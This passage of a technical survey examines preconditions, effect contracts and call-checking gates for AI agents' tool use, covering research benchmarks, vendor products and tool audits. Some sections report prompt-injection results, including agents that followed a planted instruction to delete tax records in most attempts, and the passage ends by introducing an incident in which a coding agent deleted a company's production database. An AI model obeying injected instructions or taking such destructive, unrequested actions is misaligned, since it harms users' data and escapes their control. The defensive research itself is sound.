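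Few companies adopted OWL-S. When Matthias Klusch and Zhiguo Xing searched the public web in 2008, they found about 1,500 service descriptions in OWL-S and similar languages, and only about a hundred were outside collections made for testing. The design was part of the problem. Peter Mika and colleagues criticised OWL-S in 2004 for ambiguous concepts and for having too few formal axioms to settle what a description meant. OWL also has no variables, so it can't directly express a condition such as "the card belongs to the buyer". OWL-S let authors write conditions in one of several other logical languages, so a program that could read one description couldn't necessarily read another.

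The incentives were probably a problem too, because companies had to describe their services for agents that hardly existed yet. A shop that writes contracts for its own gate benefits from them immediately. It also has less to describe formally, because a language model can choose a tool from an ordinary description, and the contract only has to determine whether the call may run.

### Inferring contracts from documentation and traces

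Writing contracts by hand is still slow when an agent has hundreds of tools. In *Contract2Tool*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) tested whether language models could write them instead. They used the contracts for causal tool filtering, a method from their earlier work that shows the agent only the tools it needs for the next step. The filter acts before the model chooses a tool, whereas a gate checks the call after the model has chosen.

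Suppose a user wants to move a meeting. The tool `update_event` requires an event identifier, which the agent doesn't have, and `search_calendar` produces one. The filter works back from the goal and shows the agent only the search tool. Once the search has supplied the identifier, the filter shows only the update tool. If the search tool's contract wrongly stated that it produces a list of events, no tool would appear to supply the identifier, and the filter might show the agent no tools.

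Each contract contains preconditions, effects, a risk label such as low, medium or high, and an optional cost. The model that writes the contract may receive only the tool's name, or also a description, a schema, short documentation, and traces that record the state before and after each call. Software then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, for example by replacing "event identifier" with the official name for that fact, and rejects anything outside the vocabulary.

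The researchers made up 100 tools for calendars, email, files and other work, including near-duplicates and tools that an agent might use too early. The next table compares the models' contracts with the correct ones, averaged over the models. Each column adds to the evidence in the column to its left.

| Measure | Name | Description | Schema | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions (F1) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
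| Effects (F1) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Correct risk labels | 63% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Fully correct contracts | 43% | 44% | 54% | 51% |

The preconditions became almost perfect once the models had the schema, probably because most preconditions in this benchmark are data that the tool takes as input, which a schema lists. A schema doesn't list a company's own rules, such as verifying a customer before a refund.

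The effects became less accurate with more documentation. Several models read that a calendar search returns a list of events and recorded that list as the search's effect, but the next tool needed an event identifier. In a trace, the identifier appears in the state after the search. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects.

Small errors in effects matter because tasks have several steps. The researchers followed the correct solution through 283 steps and checked whether the filter showed the right tool at each one. With contracts that Opus 4.8 had written from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8% and a wrong tool in the rest. If these failures were independent, the filter would show the right tool at every step in only 59% of three-step tasks (0.841³). With contracts based on traces,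 alone or combined with documentation, it showed the right tool in all 283 steps.

Four models then carried out 102 tasks with different sets of visible tools:

| Tools shown to the agent | Task success | Wrong tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.775 | 1.461 | 26,172 |
| Best five by keyword | 0.620 | 2.265 | 4,482 |
| Filter with hand-written contracts | 0.990 | 0.010 | 2,532 |
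| Filter with learned contracts | 0.980 | 0.020 | 2,528 |

Opus 4.8 produced the learned contracts when given documentation and traces. Average success was 0.010 lower with these contracts than with the hand-written ones, entirely because Claude 3.5 Haiku's success fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The averages exclude a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, because it failed almost every task even with the hand-written contracts.

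A company should expect worse results with its own tools, because the models here were given a fixed vocabulary of facts. Deciding which facts the contracts should mention is the hardest part, and someone had already done it. For example, they had decided that an event identifier is a separate fact from a list of events. The models only had to pick facts from the vocabulary. Without it, one contract might refer to a "verified customer" and another to a "confirmed identity", and the gate would not treat them as the same fact.

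The tools were also mocks that only returned prepared results. They had no expired permissions, partial failures or emails that could not be unsent. The traces came mainly from the benchmark's own correct solutions, so they recorded the changes that the tasks depended on. Real logs are messier and may never include a rare action.

Successful traces show what a tool changed but not which conditions it needed. If an identity check came before every refund in the shop's logs, the check might be compulsory or just common practice. A refund that failed without a check would be evidence that it is compulsory. If the payment tool works without a check, only someone who knows the shop's policy can say whether the check is a precondition.

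The risk labels were the weakest part. Without traces, the models got at most 67% of them right on average. Suresh Babu and Iyer point out that risk depends on the user's intentions, permissions and company policy, and they recommend that people review learned contracts for actions such as sending, deleting or sharing.

### Language models as authors of PDDL

Several teams have asked language models to write complete planning descriptions in PDDL. *ConceptAgent* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) reports an early, encouraging result for a robot. An expert wrote 42 preconditions for ten robot tools, and a language model wrote 38 from the tools' names and descriptions. Of the model's preconditions, 37 matched the expert's and one was wrong. The paper reports six missing preconditions, although 42 minus 37 is five. Either way, most of the model's errors were omissions.

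*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was a broader test and gave worse results. It tested how well 16 models could write PDDL for 101 varied domains. The models received the names and meanings of all the predicates and actions, but had to work out the preconditions and effects. For example, a model might read that a robot can unlock a door with a key of a certain shape, and have to infer that the robot must be holding the key and standing next to the door. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored an F1 of 57.6 out of 100 on preconditions, and 65.0 after up to three attempts to fix its syntax.

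Part of that low score reflects syntax errors. Only 72.3% of DeepSeek-R1's first attempts were valid PDDL, and the benchmark appears to give invalid files a score of zero. If so, the valid files averaged about 80. Most of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet errors that the researchers examined came from missing preconditions or effects, and nearly 10% of the cases had both missing and superfluous parts.

They also tried using a language model to find such errors, but it judged whether a PDDL file was correct with 55.0% accuracy, close to guessing, and caught only 45.0% of the faulty files. A newer model would probably do better, but a second model's approval is weak evidence unless someone has measured how often that model catches planted mistakes.

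The models consistently scored higher when the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects in ordinary English. They were therefore better at translating rules than at working them out. So a person who knows the shop's refund policy can write it in plain sentences, let a model translate it into a formal contract, and then test the contract.

Newer models make far fewer omissions when their drafts are checked and revised. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one action at a time. A program checks each action's syntax, and a language model looks for inconsistencies, such as two names for the same fact. Planners then try to solve a sample problem with the finished description, and if they all fail, language models use the error messages to revise it. On ten well-known planning domains,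 DeepSeek-v4-flash recovered 98% of the reference preconditions and GPT-5-mini recovered 99%. Both recovered 97% of the effects.

These percentages don't count false additions, so a description that attached every possible condition to every action would also recover 100%. The study's main score is the share of test problems that a planner can solve with the description. Leaving out preconditions can raise this score, because an action with no preconditions can always run, and the planner can then find plans that would fail in reality. Using both scores gives some protection against both kinds of error, but a shop writing its first ontology has no reference against which to count omissions. The automatic revision process can also miss omitted preconditions, because it stops as soon as one planner finds a plan.

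A few errors in a large description can still cause planning to fail. In a bartending domain with 109 preconditions and effects, GPT-5-mini recovered 93% of the preconditions and 92% of the effects, but the planner solved only 33% of the problems.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested repairing planning domains rather than writing them. They used 12 domains from an earlier study, in which Bercher and other colleagues had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. An existing symbolic method finds the smallest set of edits that makes every test pass. It doesn't use the meaning of names, so if several equally small repairs would work, it picks one arbitrarily. For instance, if someone deleted "the customer is verified" from the refund contract, this method might satisfy the tests by adding an unrelated condition that happens to block the same calls.

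Language models can use the names to find the intended repair. The best model, GLM 5.2, matched the original planted errors with an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for the symbolic method. But when it had not seen the tests, its repairs satisfied only 82% of them on average, and 6% in one domain. When the prompts included the tests, the best average was 92%. The symbolic method's repairs pass every test by design, so Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest letting a language model rank the possible repairs and a symbolic program ensure that the chosen one passes. They also caution that the models may have seen these public domains in training.

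### Learning from operating records

The PDDL studies start from a description of how the world works, but many organisations have only logs of what people did and what happened next. In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns rules from such logs and then checks its own actions against those rules.

People first write a schema that defines the types of thing, the relations between them and the permitted forms of rule. A language model then reads records in batches and proposes rules, each with the records that support it. A program admits a rule only if it fits the schema, cites at least one real record and passes the tests for its kind of rule. For example, a maintenance log might state that replacing machine A fixed a mismatch between the product it was set to make and the product in the plan. The rule drawn from this entry covers machines in general, so the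 agent can apply it when machine B has the same kind of mismatch.

As the agent works, it proposes an explanation for the current fault and a repair. The program marks each condition as true, false or unknown from the latest readings. A false condition blocks the action, but an unknown one doesn't by itself. Some actions, such as repairs, also require an explanation whose conditions are all true. This is more permissive than SecureGARD's rule that an action must wait while any requirement is unverified. It may suit a simulated factory, where a wrong repair only wastes a turn, better than it suits payments.

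The researchers tested OntoAct on hidden faults in simulated factories. In the largest factories, it fixed 90.0% of the faults, compared with 65.0% for the strongest other method, and averaged 1.6 useless repairs per task, compared with 17.8. In a survival game with altered rules, the researchers examined resource requirements that both OntoAct and a competing method had learned correctly. OntoAct's model first proposed 245 actions, 70 of which broke one of these requirements, and OntoAct's check redirected all 70 before they ran. The competing method, which stored its rules as plain text, carried out 20 rule-breaking actions out of 107.

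The last comparison suggests that a correctly learned rule is more useful when a program enforces it than when a model only reads it. The comparison leaves out rules that OntoAct failed to learn, and the researchers acknowledge that OntoAct's coverage of resource rules was incomplete. When the game changed its terrain, survival and task rules at once, OntoAct scored slightly below a simple agent with no learned rules. The factory logs were synthetic, and people still had to design the schema.

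### How SecureGARD revises its ontology

A learned rule in a security gate needs more scrutiny, because an attacker may benefit from a mistake. Xiong and colleagues therefore keep learning separate from use. SecureGARD revises its TBox offline, in the following steps:

1. **Select the evidence.** The system discards training runs that failed because of bad planning, a broken tool or an unreliable observation. It keeps those that reveal a gap or an error in the ontology.
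2. **Group it by task.** Repeated runs and variants of one user task count as a single piece of evidence, so an odd task can't establish a rule by appearing ten times.
3. **Propose rules.** A program or a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, suggests rules that use SecureGARD's four relations between actions and states. The language model sees summaries of the evidence, without raw tool outputs or particular names and addresses. It must use the existing vocabulary, and it can decline to propose anything.
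4. **Check the support.** Each rule needs evidence from several independent tasks and must correct the failures that prompted it.
5. **Check the logic.** HermiT, an OWL reasoner, tests whether the revised TBox is consistent. A list of protected conclusions must still follow from it.
6. **Check held-out cases.** Separate validation tasks can veto a rule but can't count in its favour.
7. **Choose and freeze.** The system picks the acceptable revision with the fewest additions and deletions, gives the new TBox a version number and freezes it before deployment.

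If Δ⁺ is the set of rules to add and Δ⁻ the set to remove, the revised TBox is

*T*′ = (*T* \ Δ⁻) ∪ Δ⁺,

and the last step minimises |Δ⁺| + |Δ⁻|.

To learn a *requires* rule, such as that sending an email requires a verified recipient, the system needs independent tasks in which the email could not be sent while the recipient was unverified, and others in which it could be sent once the recipient was verified. The order of events is not enough evidence, because agents may usually look up a contact before sending an email even if the lookup isn't necessary.

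A consistency check finds only contradictions, and a rule can be wrong without contradicting anything. The list of protected conclusions matters only when a revision deletes something, because adding a statement to an OWL ontology never removes a conclusion. A new *requires* rule can only add an obstacle to a tool call, but a false *establishes* rule could remove one. If the TBox wrongly stated that saving a contact establishes a verified recipient, an agent could save an attacker's address and then send the payroll there. The main protections against such a rule are support from real runs and held-out cases, and SecureGARD's separate limits on what the agent may do, which no revision can widen.

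This procedure produced the 24 rules that cut attack success on ASB from 4.3% to 0%. Ordinary task success fell slightly, from 36.5% to 34.8%, while task success under attack rose from 31.8% to 32.5%. All six of the researchers' regression checks, which cover the readiness of actions and the rule about the user's goal, still passed. Six checks are few for 24 new rules, so the ASB results are stronger evidence that the revision did no serious damage.

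Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their four relations can't yet express more complex conditions on time or dependencies between several actions, so the shop's limit of two refunds in 30 days would still need a hand-written rule.

### Why missing preconditions go unnoticed

An unnecessary precondition causes false refusals, which the customer or the agent's developer notices. In Lee and colleagues' survival game, one competing system learned conditions so strict that it could hardly plan and kept waiting, a fault visible in its logs. A missing precondition is harder to notice because it produces no error message. The call runs, the task usually succeeds, and the gap becomes visible only when someone makes a call that the precondition should have stopped.

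In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote PDDL while exploring a text game about rooms and doors, and revised it whenever a plan failed. The researchers then reused ten of the resulting domain files, all from successful runs, in new games. Only three were complete. Five left the starting room out of the action for opening a door, and two left out a condition about closed doors. These errors had not shown up in the original runs because those runs never depended on the missing parts. In the new games, agents with a complete file succeeded in 20 of 30 (67%), and those with an incomplete one in 28 of 70 (40%).

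Rivera and colleagues argue that a missing precondition leaves the robot no worse off than having no check at all, which is true if nothing else changes. But a shop that installs a gate may stop having staff review refunds, and a gap in the contract then leaves it less protected than before.

Authors can look for such gaps by deleting each precondition in turn and rerunning the tests. The address contract has three preconditions, so this takes three runs. If every test still passes after a deletion, the tests would not have shown that the precondition was missing. This method can't reveal a condition that nobody thought of, so authors should begin with the list of harms and check that the tests include at least one forbidden call for each harm.

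### When the tools change

A correct contract can become wrong without anyone editing it. The main cases call for different ways of detecting the change:

| Change to the tool | Result if the contract stays the same | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| An argument gets a new name | legitimate calls fail | compare the schema with a stored copy |
| Amounts switch from cents to dollars | the tool pays out 100 times too much | make a small test refund and check the balance |
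| The tool gains a side effect | the ABox becomes wrong | compare the full state before and after a test call |
| A new tool carries out an existing action | the gate can't map the call | refuse calls to unmapped tools |

Each contract can store the version of the tool that its author tested, or a fingerprint computed from the tool's schema. If the current tool doesn't match, the gate can refuse calls that change anything until someone reruns the tests. A schema fingerprint won't detect a change in the tool's behavior if the schema stays the same. For example, a refund tool might start issuing store credit instead of refunding the original card when that card has expired. Regular test calls in a sandbox could catch this if one of them uses an expired card.

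The ontology needs version numbers too. If the gate records the version with every verdict, an investigator can find out which rules applied. An update may also change what a fact means. If `verified` used to mean that a customer had clicked a link and now means that they have shown an identity document, customers who had only clicked a link would still count as verified because of old facts in the ABox. The author should either delete those facts or use a different name for the new meaning.

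Before releasing a new version, the shop can run old calls through it and compare the verdicts. Similarly, *DOCSCHISEL* (2026), a system that rewrites tool documentation for agents, uses failed runs to find what to improve and successful ones to check that the rewrite hasn't broken anything. For a gate, the old calls should include past refusals, because successful calls can't show that a new version has become too permissive. The calls that the old version refused and the new one allows deserve the closest reading, since nobody will complain if one is allowed by mistake.

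Learned contracts could be easier to update. Suresh Babu and Iyer propose refreshing them from new documentation and traces as tools change, with people reviewing the risky ones. Nobody has shown that this works for any of the learned systems described here. Suresh Babu and Iyer's benchmark didn't include changing tools, the rules of Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds stayed fixed while the agent acted, and Xiong and colleagues leave rapidly changing tools to future work. Automatic updates could also copy bad practice into the contracts. If staff have been skipping identity checks before giving refunds, a contract updated from recent traces could drop that requirement.

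Each contract therefore needs an owner. The developers of the refund tool know what it changes, and the finance department knows who is entitled to a refund, so neither can write the whole contract alone. The shop can name one owner for each action type and require that person's approval before a changed tool goes live. Owners will hear mostly about false refusals, which will push them to loosen the rules. A second person should therefore have to approve any change that removes a precondition or adds an effect that satisfies one.

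## What deployed systems check

Several companies now sell software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Some products describe actions in almost as much detail as an action ontology, while others check little more than the caller and the arguments. The vendors' documentation describes how the checks are designed, but not how often they stop attacks or refuse legitimate calls. Independent audits provide some of the missing evidence, mostly about whether published tools behave as described.

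### Palantir's Ontology

A company that uses Palantir's Foundry models its business as object types, such as Aircraft and Flight, and the links between them. People and agents change this data through action types, which have typed parameters, preconditions and effects. Palantir calls the whole model an Ontology.

Palantir's *Apply Action*, a reference page for developers, lists 28 kinds of value, including dates, decimals and references to objects. A reference contains only the object's primary key, such as "EMP1234", so the object's type has to come from the action's definition. If a shop's customer and order numbers overlapped, entering customer 318's number in the order field could select order 318. A reference through an interface, which covers several object types, also includes the type's name.

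Palantir's submission criteria are preconditions. Each condition compares two values, such as a property of an object and a fixed number, and builders can require all, any or none of a group of conditions to be true. The conditions don't do arithmetic, so to enforce the refund limit, the shop could store the amount left to refund on each order and require it to be at least the requested amount. If a condition depends on a user attribute the user can't access, Palantir treats the condition as failed and refuses the action.

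An action's effects are rules that create, change or delete objects and links. An action can also send a request to an outside system, and Palantir's *Explore other action types* describes two ways to do this. A "writeback webhook" sends the request first, and if the request fails, Foundry changes nothing. An ordinary webhook sends it after the changes, and the user doesn't see if it fails. If a shop used an ordinary webhook to pay refunds, its records could show a refund that the payment company never made. A writeback webhook avoids this, but if Foundry then failed to update the records, the customer would have the money but the order would still look unrefunded.

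According to Palantir's *Permissions*, new object types accept edits only through actions by default. This makes it harder for users to bypass the submission criteria. A company can also allow edits through forms, direct editing and other programming interfaces, though Palantir advises against it.

Builders can write one action for several object types. In Palantir's *Actions on interfaces*, for example, "Bug" and "Feature request" both implement an interface called "Ticket", so one action can edit either. This saves work, as a SHACL rule on a broad class does, but the submission criteria must be the same for every type. If bugs need a stricter rule, the builder has to disable the shared action for bugs and write a separate one. Foundry also doesn't yet keep action logs for these shared actions, so a mistake would be harder to investigate.

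When builders give an agent an action as a tool, Palantir lets them choose whether the action runs automatically or only after the user confirms it. The submission criteria apply in both cases. With some models, an agent can call several actions in parallel, so builders also have to consider the time between checking an action and executing it.

### Validation without current data

Version 1 of Palantir's interface has an endpoint that an agent could use to test an action before running it. Palantir's *Validate Action* warns that, to keep the endpoint fast, its checks "will not consider existing objects" or anything else stored in the platform. The endpoint checks limits on the arguments themselves, such as a minimum age of 18, but not whether a primary key is already in use or a user exists. It could therefore return a $40 refund as valid when only $30 of the order is left to refund.

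The documentation is somewhat inconsistent. The sample response on the same page contains a submission criterion that compares a first name with the name on a referenced object, and the endpoint would have to read that object to compare them. Developers should still assume that the warning applies.

The step that runs the action reads existing objects. In the aircraft example, the result depends on the aircraft's status when the action is submitted. According to Palantir's *How user edits are applied*, with Object Storage V1, the older of two storage systems, the server validates and executes an action using the same version of each object. The storage system returns an error if an object's version has changed by the time the edit arrives.

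The version 2 interface can validate and execute an action in one request, using a mode shown in the forum thread *Apply Action API v2 is not working for edits*. The version 2 reference page doesn't repeat the warning about existing objects, but it does warn that a status code of 200, the usual web code for success, means only that the server processed the request. The caller has to read the validation result to learn whether the action succeeded. A gate that recorded a refund after every 200 would add false facts to its ABox.

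In another forum thread, *How does Batch Apply Actions Evaluate if one of the actions errors*, a user tested what happens when one action in a batch fails validation. Foundry cancelled the whole batch and returned a generic internal error. Cancelling everything avoids a half-finished change, but the error does not identify which action an agent would need to fix.

Strategos, a small open-source project, shows a related problem with advance checks, which can depend on what the agent reports. Its `ontology_validate` tool lets agents compare a planned action with an ontology. lvlup-sw's *Validation*, part of the project's documentation, gives the example of an agent that wants to cancel a stock-market order. The ontology requires the order's status to be "Pending", but the agent reports that it is "Filled", so validation fails and the agent learns why.

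Strategos 2.5.0 takes the status from the agent's own request. If the agent leaves it out, Strategos treats the condition as satisfied, and an agent that wrongly gave "Pending" would also pass. Conditions on links between objects, however, fail if the link is absent. The agent also has to choose to call the tool, so its checks are only advisory unless developers add a gate.

Strategos has two features that a simple gate lacks. It divides preconditions into hard ones, which cause validation to fail if unmet, and soft ones, which only produce a warning. It also follows links and effects through the ontology to estimate how many other object types a change could affect. A developer could use that estimate to decide which actions need a person's approval.

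### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol requires a JSON Schema for each tool's inputs, but it has no standard fields for preconditions or full descriptions of effects. It has four optional hints instead. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives the default for each:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
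| `destructiveHint` | the tool may delete or overwrite data | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside systems, such as websites | true |

If a server gives no hints, an application should assume by default that the tool can destroy data and that repeating a call may cause further changes.

A server's developer writes the hints, and the protocol doesn't check them. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification therefore says that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". If clients trusted every server, a malicious one could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an application that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run it without asking the user. The specification also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be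 able to deny a tool call.

Even accurate hints leave out most of a contract. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines eight ways an agent's outside effects can go wrong, such as paying an invoice twice after a lost reply. It concludes that the hints can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to prevent these failures. For example, `idempotentHint` can mark a call as safe to repeat, but no hint describes how to find out whether the first attempt succeeded or how to undo it. The hints also describe a tool as a whole, so a chat tool has the same hints whether a message goes to a colleague or to a public channel.

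Many tools have no hints. Among 98,291 tools on remote servers that Trofimov and Novikov could reach, 26.0% had none. One publisher supplied 45% of those tools and gave all of them hints. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on servers that run on the user's own computer had no hints. All 2,766 had usable schemas, so developers describe the form of a call much more reliably than its risks. Afsar drew 400 servers at random, but the sample excludes the 205 that could not complete the first exchange of messages.

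The Model Context Protocol's tool annotations may become more detailed. The project has set up a group to review the existing hints and six proposed changes, and the review includes whether a tool's results should have annotations too.

The July 2026 specification also removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server can no longer use the connection to record that a customer has proved their identity. Either the server must store that fact under an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls, or the gate must track it.

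### Who asks for confirmation

Either side of the protocol can ask a person to approve a call. The host, the application the user works in, can ask before sending the call. The server can also ask by sending a question for the host to show the user, if the host supports this. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code on both sides and found that each often leaves it to the other to ask for approval.

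The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step on the server, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. They found 168 tools that ask the user for confirmation by default. If the host can't show the request, 30 of these run anyway, and another 100 run if the model sets a confirmation argument. The developers of one mapping server turned off its confirmation step on the grounds that host applications already ask users to confirm.

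Of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. A hint that a tool is destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41. The main exception is OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that uses such hints to decide when to ask for approval.

Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the call could run without a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which the researchers assessed from documentation, lowered the share to 47.5%.

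If every host prompted users about any tool that lacked a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label, the share for the 25 applications would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample missed many destructive tools. Including them raises the estimate to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Users would also see many more unnecessary prompts. For tools that the researchers' search program wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of application pairs that prompt users would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

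A confirmation argument doesn't help if the model fills it in. In one experiment, agents ran on a server whose delete tool required such an argument, and they encountered a planted instruction to delete a file of tax records. Even when the instruction didn't mention the argument, the agents supplied it and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts. The models were inexpensive ones, and one of the five, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never attempted the deletion.

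### Rules on each call in AgentCore

A company can add its own rules without changing the agent or the tool. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a product for this on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its policy engine allows or denies each call that passes through a gateway, but it can't check calls that reach a tool by another route.

Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that each rule refers to a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and may add conditions. In simplified form, a rule for the shop could be:

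```
permit (principal, action == Action::"create_refund", resource)
when   { principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
         context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

This lets support staff's agents issue refunds of up to $50. The engine denies any call that no rule permits (Classmethod, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2026), so a new tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule for it. The same article reports that AWS added support for Guardrails, its content filters, in June 2026.

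AWS generates a Cedar schema from the gateway's list of tools, and every policy must fit that schema, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. This requirement can catch a misspelled argument name before the policy goes into use. But if the tool's own schema gives the order number as plain text, the generated schema won't specify that the text should identify an order.

The rule above also can't block a $40 refund when only $30 remains, because the balance isn't part of the call. AWS offers interceptors for checks like this, custom code that runs before or after each call. An interceptor could look up the balance, but the shop would have to write and maintain that code, and the balance could change between the lookup and the payment.

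AWS also lets people describe a rule in ordinary language and converts it to Cedar. The conversion can be wrong, but it happens once, so someone can read and test the result. After that, the rules always give the same answer to the same request.

### Typed actions in Salesforce

Salesforce builds checks into its agents' action definitions. In its notation, a refund action could look like this:

```
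issue_refund:
    inputs:
        order_id: string
        amount: currency
    require_user_confirmation: True
    target: "flow://Issue_Refund"
```

The confirmation setting requires the customer to agree before the agent runs the action. A customer who wanted an exchange can then stop the refund, but a customer's agreement doesn't establish that they are entitled to the money.

The types in Salesforce's Agent Script are weaker than an ontology's. The *Agent Script Reference* lists types for currency and dates, but it marks the type for record identifiers as deprecated and advises developers to use plain text instead. An action's definition also has no field for a precondition, so a rule about an order's balance has to go into the agent's script or the program that the action starts.

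The script can leave fewer choices to the model. A developer can make an action, such as a check of business hours, run every time, or fill in an argument from a stored variable. If a required argument has no assigned source, the model tries to supply it from the conversation.

By default, an action's outputs also stay in the agent's context for the whole session. In one of Salesforce's examples, an action sends the customer a verification code and returns the same code to the agent, without using the setting that would hide it. An agent built this way could reveal the code to someone who is supposed to prove that they received it.

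### A language model as the judge

Google's semantic governance policies, released in preview in November 2026, use a language model to check whether each proposed call matches the user's request and follows the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English. If the call fails either check, the system replaces the model response containing it with a denial message before the agent receives it.

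*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent. One rule allows the agent to send unreleased results only to company addresses, so an email to the controller passes and one to an outside investor fails. The agent then reads a document with a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts. No rule covers deletion, but the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

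This check could catch the unwanted refund that the shop's contract allows. But the verdict depends on how the judge reads the conversation, and Google warns that verdicts may vary. It recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them, and keeping other controls in place.

The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. It doesn't look up facts, so Google advises developers to include any facts a rule needs, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions. That works for a date but not for a balance that changes with every refund. One of Google Cloud's sample rules allows shipping only to addresses that someone has already validated. If the judge can learn that an address was validated only from the conversation, a false statement there might mislead it. SecureGARD avoids this problem by keeping free text out of its ABox.

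The judge also doesn't check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* therefore requires agents to call their models without streaming.

### Coverage, repeatability and upkeep

The products differ most in which facts they can consult:

| System | What the check can use | Repeatability | What people maintain |
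|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir actions | user, arguments and current objects | same verdict for the same data | object types, actions and criteria |
| AgentCore Policy | user, tool and arguments | same verdict for the same request | Cedar rules, and code for any lookups |
| Salesforce actions | argument types and the customer's answer | types are fixed, but answers vary | action definitions and the programs behind them |
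| Google's policies | conversation, instructions and rules | verdicts may vary | plain-English rules and the facts they need |

Only Palantir's criteria can use stored data to block the $40 refund directly. They take the most preparation, because a company first has to model its orders and payments. Google's rules take the least, since an administrator can write a sentence and start testing it. But editing that sentence can change verdicts in ways that are hard to predict, so the company has to keep reviewing the verdicts.

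A shop could combine the designs by using fixed rules to enforce the refund limit and then a language-model judge to look for refunds the customer didn't request. If the judge can only refuse calls, its mistakes can't override the fixed rules, though it could still refuse valid calls.

### Whether tools do what their descriptions promise

All of these checks assume that a tool does what its developer says. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested this assumption on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They asked a language model both whether each tool's description matched its code and whether the two conflicted. If the answers contradicted each other, the model reviewed both arguments and then decided.

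The system flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common fault was a description that included something the code didn't do. About a quarter of the flagged tools had side effects that their descriptions left out. In the paper's example, a weather tool also saves the user's query and updates their profile. A contract based on the tool's description would wrongly class it as read-only.

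The true number is probably somewhat higher. People checked 200 flagged tools and 200 that had passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed faults. If those rates hold for all 17,030 tools that had a usable description, the number with a real inconsistency is about

0.96 × 1,907 + 0.025 × 15,123 ≈ 2,200,

or 13% of them. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five missed faults. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all.

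The tools in research benchmarks have similar faults. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang audited four benchmarks by turning the promises in each tool's documentation into executable contracts, which are conditions that a program can test. For three of the benchmarks, they ran a program that called each tool in a fresh simulated environment and compared the state before and after. They checked the fourth by reading its code manually.

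One tool in τ²-bench adds data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation states that the line must be active, but a developer had disabled the check. When called on a suspended line, the tool added 40 gigabytes and an $80 charge. A gate that relied on the tool to enforce this condition would have let the call through.

In MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records, the tool returns a success message for a requested change without making it. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent never sees the disclosure. The grader accepts the success message as evidence, so the score measures whether the agent sent the right request. A gate that recorded effects from such messages would add false assertions to its ABox.

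The main audit found seven defects among 34 tools that are supposed to change data. Bellibatlu and colleagues later checked all 25 such tools in AgentDojo, the benchmark used for many of the injection results, and found that at least five didn't match their documentation. For example, one tool is documented as removing a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appears in searches. They don't claim that these defects changed any published score. None of τ²-bench's reference solutions triggers either of its two confirmed defects, although an agent that takes a different route might.

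A contract test of this kind can show that a tool is faulty, but passing it is weak evidence that the tool is correct. The researchers planted 51 faults in real benchmark tools, and their program detected only 11. In most of the misses, the contract covered the fault, but none of the test calls made the faulty tool behave differently.

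## What reported incidents show

In three widely reported incidents, agents deleted data their users wanted to keep, with no attacker involved. Users, companies and journalists have published enough about each incident to work out roughly what a gate would have needed to stop it.

### A production database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026.

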